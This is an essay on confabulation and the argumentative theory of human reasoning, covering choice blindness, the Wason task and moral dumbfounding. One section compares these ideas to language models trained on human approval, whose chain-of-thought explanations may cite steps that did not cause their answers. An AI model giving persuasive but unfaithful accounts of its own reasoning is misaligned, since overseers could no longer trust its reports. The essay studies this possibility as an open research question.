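# Reasoning as justification and the evolution of persuasive self-explanation

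## Stated reasons and actual causes

People who are asked why they took a job or disliked a film usually answer at once. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether such answers describe what produced the choice. Several theories hold that humans evolved to give reasons mainly to convince others and defend themselves, rather than to report their true motives. Researchers now ask a similar question about AI language models, which explain their answers fluently and which developers train partly on human approval. Both debates concern the *stated reason*, which is the reason a person or model gives for a belief, choice or answer, whether or not that reason played any part in producing it.

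The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a supposed consumer survey. In it, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices through the smell of the garments. When they asked people to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When they asked outright whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

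Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer a "why" question by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by remembering how they decided. For example, the fineness of a stocking's knit is a more plausible reason to like it than its place on a table. In a second experiment testing this idea, women read a long file on a job applicant in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for judgements of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect them, and were about as accurate as the readers on both judgements. People can therefore report the causes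 of a judgement correctly by relying on a good general theory of people, without introspecting on the particular decision.

### How far the stocking study goes

The psychologists Smith and Miller raised a serious objection to the stocking result in 1978, which Newell and Shanks restated in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Shoppers generally inspect a row of goods from left to right. Suppose they compare each pair with the one before and switch whenever the new pair is no worse. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead them to the pair on the far right. Position would then determine only the order of inspection, and shoppers would be right to say that they had judged the stockings on quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously swayed by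 the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection should be judged only on how well it reports the process.

This seems right, but it does not make everything the shoppers believed true. No pair was better than its neighbour, and Newell and Shanks accept that the rule can leave people wrongly convinced that one was. But a commentator, writing alongside Newell and Shanks' review, points out that the set-up is unusual. Identical goods give nobody a good reason to prefer one, so any reason a person offers is bound to be wrong. The commentator compares this to judging colour vision by how well people see colour in dim light. Nisbett and Wilson had also conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position just to avoid looking foolish.

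A later experiment avoids part of the difficulty because its participants chose between options that really differed. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice. Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when later reports of having noticed something are included. They caught somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

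Independent raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, scored participants' explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons for genuine choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. That feature cannot have caused the original choice. This is *confabulation*, a false account of one's own behaviour that the speaker gives sincerely. The stocking study could show a mismatch between stated reasons and actual causes only across a group, whereas the swap shows it in a single person's answer. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method, which they named choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's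 work.

Still, not everyone confabulated. Some participants praised a smile while holding the photograph of a solemn face, evidently remembering the one they had wanted, and many answers were too vague to show which woman they described. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism, but suggested that people may also invent many of their ordinary reasons, since reports about swapped and unswapped photographs looked so alike. The similarity is consistent with this but does not establish it, because a true report and an invented one can sound the same.

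More recent work is evidence against the sweeping version of this claim. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine listed attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with weights inferred statistically from the choices. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Roughly half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded them. Participants also identified their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, a comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had said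 would count as evidence of real self-knowledge. So people can often say what they weighed when they have knowingly weighed something. They are more likely to invent reasons when there was little to weigh, or when somebody has misled them about what they chose.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish a *normative reason*, a consideration that counts in favour of an act, from a *motivating reason*, a consideration for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a British finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. If she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, and not a good one for a finance minister.

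Now suppose she talks to the press about child obesity. She is giving what the philosopher Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, calls an *advertised* reason, which is a consideration that a person presents, to others or to herself, as a good one. An advertised reason need not be good, and it need not have moved the person who gives it. The minister's reason is good but did not move her, and she is lying because she knows that it didn't. The man with the photograph of the dark-haired woman is confabulating, because he doesn't know that the reason he gives is not what moved him.

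Dogramaci treats a motivating reason simply as a cause of the thing it is a reason for, which is adequate for most purposes. The encyclopedia entry is more careful and distinguishes reasons that explain an act but neither favoured it nor motivated the person. If position did lead shoppers to choose the stockings on the right, it was a reason of this kind, because no shopper counted it in the stockings' favour. A stated reason can therefore mislead by omitting a cause the speaker never considered or by citing a consideration that had no effect on the act.

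### Taking the reason away

An explanation with the second fault is *causally idle*, meaning that it cites a factor that did not help produce the behaviour. A *faithful* explanation names the factors that did. A cited factor is idle if removing it, while keeping everything else the same, would leave the behaviour unchanged. For example, if the minister would have pressed ahead with the tax even if it did nothing for children's health, child obesity was idle in her decision.

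In one such test, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full text, while others read it without a passage describing the mess in the baby's crib, a passage describing the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages moving by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had heightened the effect. Their explanation was convincing, but the test found no support for it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some students may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

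The test can miss real causes. Nobody can read the same story for the first time twice, so experimenters compare groups, and an average can hide individuals whom the passage did affect. The test can also miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. A lamp on mains power with a reserve battery stays lit when someone unplugs it, even though the mains had been powering it. Similarly, a person may act on one motive while holding another that would have been enough. An unchanged outcome is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the removed factor had no effect. Some of this is easier with a language model, because an experimenter can run the same model again on the same input with one item deleted.

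Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate matter from whether it convinces. Imagine a manager who turns down an applicant for a delivery job:

- She says that the applicant cannot drive, and that is what decided it. The explanation is convincing and faithful.
- She says that the applicant lacks experience. In fact she disliked his accent, and would have refused him with ten more years behind him. The explanation is just as convincing, and idle.
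- She says that she saw him just before lunch, when she was hungry and short-tempered, and that an hour later she would have hired him. Suppose this is true. The explanation is faithful, and nobody will accept it as a justification.

A listener who hears only the words cannot reliably tell the first case from the second. The third manager has given the most candid account and will probably make the worst impression because of it. If she learns from the reaction, she will talk about experience next time.

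### Evolved to persuade, without meaning to deceive

Some theorists think something like the manager's lesson took place over human evolution. Their claims rest on a technical sense of "function", which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) define in *Why do humans reason?* as an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted in a population. A trait may have more than one function. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but their flat-soled stance suits walking better, and Mercier and Sperber take that as strong evidence that walking is their main function. They infer the function of human reasoning from its features in the same way.

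An evolved function in this sense is a fact about a trait's history, not a purpose in anybody's head. A child who reaches for ripe fruit wants something sweet and has no plan to store energy, even if the taste for sweetness spread because it led the child's ancestors to calories. Likewise, a person may offer a reason sincerely although the ability to offer reasons spread because reasons persuaded people. Saying that the ability evolved to persuade explains why it exists, but does not imply that a speaker intends to deceive on a given occasion.

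Persuasion need not involve falsehood either. Mercier and Sperber observe that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, because receivers who regularly lost by listening would stop. A true claim backed by a sound argument can persuade, and as Dogramaci notes, Mercier and Sperber reject the idea that reasoning is just a device for manipulating others. The evolutionary claim casts doubt more narrowly on speakers' accounts of their own motives. If reasons spread because of their effect on listeners, accuracy about those motives would have been favoured only so far as it improved that effect, and listeners can seldom check such accounts.

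### Language models and approval training

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers then train it further to make its answers more useful and acceptable. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can more plainly be called *approval training*. People read two of the model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to build a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs, and then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well.

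*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) outlines the standard version, in which a formula called the Bradley–Terry model relates the scores to the picks. If outputs A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. The formula depends only on which output raters prefer, not on why the language model produced it. Raters also have the usual human weaknesses. In Wu's experiment, people comparing AI responses failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter swapped their choice.

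Many models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, reads like a record of how the model reached the answer. But it is also output, and a step in it may have had no effect on the answer, just as the knit a shopper mentions may have had no effect on the shopper's choice.

Natural selection changes which genes are common in a population over many generations, while approval training adjusts the numbers inside a single program over a much shorter time. In both, an audience's response helps decide what persists, and the audience usually sees the explanation but not the cause. This resemblance proves little by itself. Evidence that a model's explanation is wrong about the cause of its answer doesn't show that people find it convincing, and neither finding shows that approval training is responsible. The question for both people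 and models is whether selection by an audience produces self-explanations that suit the audience rather than the facts.

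## Reasoning as a tool for argument

The argumentative theory of reasoning explains how listeners could have shaped the human ability to reason. Mercier and Sperber set it out in their 2011 paper and developed it in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly because it lets people produce arguments that convince others and judge the arguments others offer. The book adds a second function, justifying one's own conduct. Psychologists have more often assumed that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions, largely by correcting mistaken intuitions. Mercier and Sperber doubt this because people who reason alone often defend them instead.

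They use *inference* for any mental process that derives new information from old, such as guessing a stranger's mood from her face, and they hold that people are never aware of the process itself. They define *reasoning* more narrowly, as inference in which a person thinks about reasons, either by looking for considerations that support a conclusion or by judging whether given considerations support it. Thinking of reasons to spend next summer's holiday in Spain is reasoning in this sense, but just imagining the holiday is not.

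### Why speakers argue

People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to lies. A few signals are guaranteed to be honest. Only a strong stag can carry large antlers, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. Most human claims have no such guarantee, and Mercier and Sperber argue that people therefore need *epistemic vigilance*, which means checking both the speaker and the message before accepting what is said. Hearers judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, which even three-year-olds are beginning to do. Hearers also compare the message with what they already believe, and become suspicious if the two conflict.

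Vigilance protects hearers, but it also leads them to reject true messages. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. Martin tells her to take line B instead. If she has no particular reason to trust him on this, she may well ignore him, even though he is right. But if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. She is willing to accept this premise and can see for herself that it supports his advice, so she has to trust only his word about line A, not his judgement about the best route.

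Speakers who can argue get more messages across than speakers who rely on trust alone, and hearers who can judge arguments accept useful information they would otherwise have refused. Mercier and Sperber think each ability encouraged the growth of the other. Once hearers checked messages for coherence, speakers gained by displaying it, and hearers then gained by detecting messages that only seemed coherent.

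### What a convincing argument is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a hearer can learn from an argument. Suppose people make 200 claims, half of them true. They can find a convincing argument for 80% of the true claims but only 30% of the false ones, because true claims usually have more evidence behind them. A hearer will then encounter convincing arguments for 80 true claims and 30 false ones. Hearing a convincing argument therefore raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 80 / (80 + 30), or about 73%.

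If speakers become more skilful and can find a convincing argument for 70% of false claims, while the rate for true claims stays at 80%, the chance that a convincingly argued claim is true falls to 80 / (80 + 70), or about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The hearer now meets 150 convincing arguments rather than 110, but learns much less from them. Arguments are informative only to the extent that they are harder to find for false claims than for true ones, which depends on both the facts and how demanding hearers are.

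In Mercier and Sperber's account, reasoning has to serve hearers who want the truth as well as speakers who want agreement, because people would stop listening if they did not benefit from it. Speakers can still use a bad argument in the hope that nobody notices. But in their response to the commentaries on their 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber say the misunderstanding they are most eager to correct is that reasoning is merely a means of manipulation.

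Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, asked how reasoning could be beneficial if speakers put little effort into their arguments and audiences usually accept them. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, replied that the benefit comes from evaluating arguments. He argued that one-sided arguments would mislead people if nobody examined them, but listeners have a reason to examine them fairly because rejecting good information harms them.

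The mechanism should work less well when speakers explain their own motives, because listeners can seldom check them. If Martin says he spoke up only out of concern for Sarah, when he actually wanted company on line B, she can do little more than judge whether this sounds like him. She is probably close to the 53% case.

### Intuitions about what supports what

Mercier and Sperber think that arguments come from one kind of intuition, about whether one thing supports another, and not from a faculty separate from intuition. For example, someone who smells sour milk knows at once not to drink it. Mercier suggests that the same intuition makes "You shouldn't drink this milk because it smells bad" seem a good argument. Similarly, most people immediately feel the force of Descartes' "I think, therefore I am", although philosophers still disagree about whether and why it is a good argument. A person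 can deliberately link many such steps into a long argument, but each step rests on an intuition that it follows from the last.

The steps of an argument therefore need not match how the speaker reached the conclusion. Suppose a customer distrusts a salesman because of his smile, then notices that the contract has no refund clause. The missing clause is a good reason not to sign, but the customer had already decided. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that the justifications people give in reasoning experiments probably played no part in producing their answers, and add that this is generally true of the reasons people produce. On this view, most stated reasons do not cause the conclusions they support, even when they are sound as arguments.

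"Generally" may be too strong. As the previous section described, people choosing between homes or films could often report accurately which attributes they had weighed. Mercier and Sperber also allow that people sometimes reach a belief by reflecting on the reasons for it. This happens, for example, when an argument changes a listener's mind.

### What the theory predicts

A speaker who wants to convince someone gains little by thinking of arguments for the other side. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to show a *myside bias*, the tendency to find reasons for one's own view more readily than reasons against it. Psychologists usually treat this bias, which many call confirmation bias, as a defect, but it is what one would expect if reasoning evolved to persuade.

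Speakers should also be lazy. Mercier imagines Martin and Sarah choosing a flat. Martin wants the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah objects that it would lengthen hers, and he answers that she commutes only twice a week, while he commutes every weekday. His opening argument would have been stronger if he had anticipated her objection, but she might instead have said that her new route would be unsafe, that she would have to travel at rush hour, or that she has had the longer commute for years. Waiting for her objection takes less effort than trying to anticipate it.

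Hearers, by contrast, should reject weak arguments and accept strong ones, even those that contradict their beliefs. Discussion should therefore help when people disagree but all want the right answer, since each person argues for one view and the others reject the bad arguments. When everyone already agrees, people add arguments for the shared view without examining them, and their opinions may become more extreme.

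These predictions differ in how well they test the theory. Mercier points out that good reasoning in groups is weak evidence on its own, because people who think reasoning serves the individual wouldn't expect it to fail in groups either. Poor reasoning by people working alone is stronger evidence. Mercier and Sperber also name findings that would count against their theory, such as evidence that people are deeply biased against arguments that challenge their views, or that myside bias occurs throughout human thought and not just in reasoning.

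### Alone and in groups

The best-known test uses a puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people pick the E and the 4. The correct answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

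About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, whereas Mercier and Sperber, citing experiments by Moshman and Geil, report that 80% of groups solve it. Transcripts show that most participants changed their answer only when somebody had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong, so the groups were not simply deferring to their cleverest member. Many groups probably had nobody who could solve the puzzle alone, since only about 41% of groups of five would include such a person by chance. The successful groups without one must have worked out the answer together, and Mercier and Sperber cite other studies in which this happened. Extra motivation does not seem to explain the gain, since paying people for correct answers does little to improve their performance.

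When the rule in the same puzzle says that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, people still pick the E and the 4, which is now correct. They seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions. The bias appears afterwards, when they look for reasons to justify their choice instead of checking it. People do better when they want the rule to be false. In a 2002 study by Dawson and colleagues, the rule attributed a good or bad trait to every member of some group. When people belonged to the group and the trait was bad, more than half found the right answer, compared with under 20% in the other conditions. Many people who fail the puzzle are therefore able to solve it, but don't want to prove themselves wrong.

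Macchi and Bagassi gave people a problem about a man who buys a horse and sells it at a profit, then buys it back for more than he sold it for and again sells it at a profit. Many people wrongly count the higher price as a loss. Seeing the correct calculation changed their minds only when it came with an explanation of their particular mistake. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants did not discuss the problem in groups, and that an older study found people did correct themselves in groups. They accept that it would count against their theory if people with the right answer usually could not explain why it was right.

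### Rejecting one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge the same argument differently when they believe someone else produced it. They adapted the swapped-photograph method. In the first experiment, 237 people answered five short logic problems and wrote a justification for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer alongside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers showed participants a false version of their earlier answer and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

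Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed the trick. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They did so more often when it defended a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%).

The second experiment, with 174 people, asked participants for a quick, intuitive answer before they wrote any argument. Writing the argument did little to correct them. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's discussion gives 5% for the wrong answers, which would support the same conclusion.) Yet when their own arguments were presented as someone else's, participants who had not noticed the trick rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Practice does not explain the improvement, because the average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after people wrote their arguments.

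Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the concern that the participants who noticed the swap, whom the researchers excluded, tended to be those who had done well on the problems. The rest may have been paying little attention. That could explain why they missed the swap, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that some participants never judged the argument. Whenever a participant's real answer was wrong, the answer the researchers attributed to them was right, so they could have kept it simply because it looked right on a second reading. Participants also rejected about two-fifths of the arguments for right answers, probably in part out of loyalty to an answer they believed was their own. The study is good evidence that people hold other people's arguments to a higher standard than their own,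 but weaker evidence that they judge those arguments fairly.

### How fair are hearers?

Some research suggests that listeners can tell strong arguments from weak ones. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some heard data on how graduate schools choose applicants, while others heard a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should have to take exams too. The strong arguments persuaded students much more than the weak ones when the exam would affect them personally.

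But another experiment from the same year, by Lord and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods and reached opposite conclusions, and each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber attribute this to participants mostly producing objections rather than evaluating the studies. Mercier adds that readers cannot put their objections to the author, so the objections go unanswered and may leave readers more confident than before.

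This may be right, but it makes the prediction difficult to test. A defender of the theory can attribute any unfair judgement to objections the person thought up along the way. Mercier and Sperber admit that the two processes are hard to study separately, and Mercier lists as an open question whether prior beliefs bias evaluation itself.

The most direct evidence that people evaluate arguments fairly comes from problems with provable answers. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer were just as likely as less confident people to accept an argument for the right one. Mercier and Sperber report that in a later study, people's evaluation of equally strong arguments did not seem to depend on whether they trusted the source. But proofs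 leave little room for bias, so people may be less fair when they evaluate other kinds of arguments, including most arguments about the death penalty.

In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's 2011 paper, the psychologist Christopher Wolfe questioned whether one-sidedness helps speakers. In his experiments, readers agreed more with essays that raised and rebutted opposing arguments than with essays that left them out. Students' essays were also just as one-sided when they had to argue against their own opinion. Mercier and Sperber replied that these students had ready-made arguments, so they never had to think up arguments against themselves. They added that writing essays is no more a basic skill of argument than writing novels is a basic skill of language. In conversation, a speaker can deal with an objection when it comes up. The reply is reasonable, but it means the theory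 has to be tested mainly in live conversation, which is harder to study.

### Children, other cultures and chatbots

If people evolved to argue, basic skills of argument should appear early and in every culture. Mercier describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard two characters explain which way a dog had gone. The children tended to believe the one who had seen the dog over the one who repeated the claim as if it were a reason. But in another experiment, children up to age eight had trouble telling strong arguments from poor ones when someone was defending an unequal division of resources.

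The philosopher Cathal O'Madagain has pointed out that a young child might treat "I saw the dog" as a separate piece of news and not as a reason for anything. Mercier and Sperber accept this, but note that children of the same age also produce arguments. They add that adults in many societies rarely give children reasons, and cite a study in which Maya children could still tell some strong arguments from weak ones. This is evidence that children do not need adults to teach them to evaluate arguments, though they might still learn from one another.

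Discussion also helps in varied settings. In examples from Mercier's 2016 review, groups of five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and college students outperformed individuals on problems with provable answers, as did groups in France, Japan and a traditional Maya community. On less clear-cut tasks, such as detecting lies, forecasting events and diagnosing patients, the gains were much smaller, at around 30% or less. Mercier chose these studies as illustrations, so although they show that the benefit extends beyond one population, they do not show how often discussion fails.

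More recent experiments replace the human opponent with a chatbot. In a 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mercier cites studies in which conversations with a chatbot had large and lasting effects on people's attitudes, and others in which chatbots appeared to benefit from discussion with one another much as people do. These results fit the claim that argument works best as a dialogue. They provide little evidence about why reasoning evolved, and the fact that people were persuaded does not show that they judge arguments well. Testing that would also require measuring how easily the same chatbots could persuade people of something false.

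### Why spread one's own beliefs?

Dogramaci objects that the theory does not explain how myside bias benefits the speaker. A speaker can gain by making others believe whatever suits the speaker, but myside bias helps people defend what they already believe, and spreading those beliefs may do them no good. Someone who tells others how to find food, for example, may get more help gathering it or have less to eat.

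Dogramaci divides the possible cases by who has the better evidence:

- If speaker and hearer have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the hearer to be the one who has misjudged it, so there is no general benefit in pushing the speaker's view.
- If the speaker has better evidence and knows it, the speaker can simply share that evidence, which requires no bias.
- If the speaker has better evidence without knowing it, pushing the view might help. But a speaker who follows this policy blindly will push just as hard when the hearer's evidence is better.

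Mercier, replying to a draft of Dogramaci's paper, suggested that when two people disagree, it is best for both to start by assuming they are right and let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci answers that this needs an argument. Philosophers disagree about whether people should hold firm or give way when others disagree with them, and it is not obvious that holding firm leads to the truth faster.

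The 2017 book offers a further defence, based on dividing up the work. In its example, two engineers, Ella and Dick, must choose a design for a bridge they will build together. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. If each argues for one design and judges the other's case, each has to find only half as many arguments as if both had researched both designs. Dogramaci grants that this could help with bridges or mathematical proofs, where relevant considerations are hard to find, but argues that in ordinary life they are usually easy to find, and that when people miss them, the cause is often myside bias itself.

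Mercier and Sperber published their replies to critics before Dogramaci's paper appeared, but some of their earlier points bear on it. In 2011 they noted that people in a discussion often have different information, so each is often better placed to find support for the option they favour. Ella, for example, may prefer suspension bridges because she has built several. This is at least one reason why it could be efficient for people to argue their own side. Mercier and Sperber also observed that most everyday arguments concern local matters, such as whether to walk or take the bus. In a joint decision like this, the speaker has a stake in the result. Sarah's belief that another flat is better than the one in Brooklyn partly reflects her own commute, so she benefits directly if Martin comes to share it.

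Dogramaci's objection remains serious for plain matters of fact, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Mercier and Sperber cannot answer it by saying that discussion makes the group wiser, because they say that reasoning evolved through its benefits to individuals. They also say that speakers argue for claims they would benefit from having others believe. That would answer the objection only if people tended to believe such claims themselves, which is roughly what some theorists of self-deception propose.

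### Reasoning for oneself

Many psychologists still think that reasoning mainly helps the person who does it. Several commentators on the 2011 paper defended versions of this view. Jonathan Evans suggested that reasoning may have evolved for argument and later come to improve individual thought. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran proposed that reasoning is for private deliberation, even though it takes the form of a dialogue with oneself. Mercier and Sperber accept that private benefits may be a secondary function. But they ask why private reasoning should resemble a dialogue if it did not evolve for one, since computer programs typically construct logical arguments without dialogue. This is suggestive, but people might also think in dialogue because they learned to reason by talking.

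Mercier and Sperber also defend their theory by defining reasoning narrowly. Planning, imagining and anticipating the future help people to decide, but under this definition they count as reasoning only when the person is considering reasons. This makes the theory easier to defend but narrows what it explains. Mascarenhas (2019) argues that the theory is an important advance in understanding one part of what people call reasoning, and that it does not discredit earlier research on the rest. Mercier and Sperber largely agree, and say they were disputing the more specific claim that deliberate reasoning exists to correct people's intuitions.

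Mercier acknowledges that published research on people reasoning alone over-represents bad outcomes, partly because they are easier to publish. Bad outcomes are also the only ones that can separate the two theories. If reasoning leads people to the option they can most easily justify, this shows only when that option is not the best one. For example, people often choose a complicated gadget over a simpler one at the same price because they find it hard to justify getting fewer features, even though they would enjoy the simpler one more. But other people usually have sensible views about what makes a good choice, so an option that is easy to defend to them is often a good one. Someone who shops alone for the most defensible purchase may therefore choose well most of the time.

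## Giving reasons to protect one's reputation

The second function that Mercier and Sperber propose for reasoning is justifying one's own conduct. For example, Anna might stay home from a colleague's leaving party because she dreads small talk, without noticing that this is why. Her colleagues will form an opinion of her absence whether or not she explains it. When one of them asks, she says that she doesn't go out the night before an early shift. She believes this and her colleagues accept it, but the early shift didn't cause her to stay home, since she would have done the same before a late one. Her reason also commits her to a rule, because her colleagues will now expect her to stay in before other early shifts and may notice if she doesn't.

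In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) explain why answers like Anna's matter. Humans cooperate with people outside their families more than any other primate does, and this cooperation would not last unless they judged how competent and fair their partners were. People see little of each other's behaviour, and most of what they see can be interpreted in several ways, so they rely heavily on testimony and gossip. Mercier and Sperber argue that a good reputation is necessary for social success and also for biological fitness. People therefore benefit from explaining themselves well and from checking what others tell them.

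Not every explanation justifies what a person said or did. Mercier and Sperber give the example of someone who accounts for an answer in an experiment by saying "I'm too tired to think," which may be true but doesn't support the answer. Anna's dread of small talk would likewise have explained her absence without excusing it. In passages Dogramaci quotes from their book, Mercier and Sperber say that people who justify themselves present their motives as meeting a norm, and present themselves as having been motivated by that norm.

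### Lawyers and press secretaries

Haidt's (2001) *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* describes something similar in moral judgement. In Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, a person first has an intuition, a sudden sense that an act is good or bad, without being aware of the steps behind it. The person then looks for arguments that support this verdict and offers them to others, more like a lawyer building a case than a judge seeking the truth. Haidt thinks these arguments seldom persuade anyone, and that when they do, they work by setting off new intuitions in the listener. Friends also influence one another without argument. Someone whose friend complains about Robert may turn against him without considering what Robert's reasons might have been.

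Haidt's model allows for some private reasoning. People occasionally reach a verdict by logic alone, or come to feel differently by imagining themselves in another person's place. He considers reasoning by logic alone rare, except perhaps among philosophers. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that this understates the role of reasoning, because reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement and may have produced that judgement earlier. For example, someone who gave up meat after months of thought may now feel instant distaste at the sight of a steak.

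The psychologist Robert Kurzban, in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), compares the conscious self to a government's press secretary. A press secretary defends decisions that other people made, sometimes without knowing why they made them, and can deny an embarrassing fact more comfortably if nobody has told them about it. Kurzban thinks the part of the mind that talks has much the same relationship to the systems that produce behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, since press secretaries know they speak for someone else, whereas people explaining their own behaviour often think they are describing their own decisions.

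These accounts agree that explanations usually come after decisions, but they differ about the audience. Mercier and Sperber think listeners can recognise a good reason even when it is unwelcome, and in their book they argue against the view that moral arguments have no effect. Haidt is much more pessimistic. Kurzban's comparison concerns what the speaker knows, so it could be right even if listeners were poor judges.

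They also differ about what people are defending. A press secretary defends the government's own conduct, whereas most of Haidt's examples are verdicts on strangers. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, the great majority of findings on motivated reasoning (reasoning steered towards a conclusion favoured in advance) concern judgements about oneself. For example, people readily find evidence that they are clever or healthy. Moral verdicts can also bias later reasoning, according to the review, but the evidence is broader for people defending themselves.

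### The story of Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then search for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, although nothing bad happens in the story. Many eventually say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt and colleagues call this *moral dumbfounding*.

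They first reported it in 2000, in an unpublished experiment with only 31 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how the students also heard a story about cannibalism and a dilemma about stealing a drug to save a life. The experimenters invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls. The researchers expected the students to reason normally about the drug and to be dumbfounded about everything else. At first 20% said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and this rose to 32% after an interviewer challenged their reasons.

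The story tests whether a stated reason actually influenced the verdict. Haidt and colleagues removed harm from the case and found that people still condemned it, so harm did not seem to have produced the verdict. But the test works only if readers believe that no harm occurred.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many readers did not believe the story's claims that no harm would result. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them.

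In their second study, the researchers reproduced dumbfounding and then questioned the people who showed it. Of 28 students, 21 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, and none of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their verdict. The interviewer told them that "no harm has occurred or will occur". The average number of reasons students picked from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most students said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

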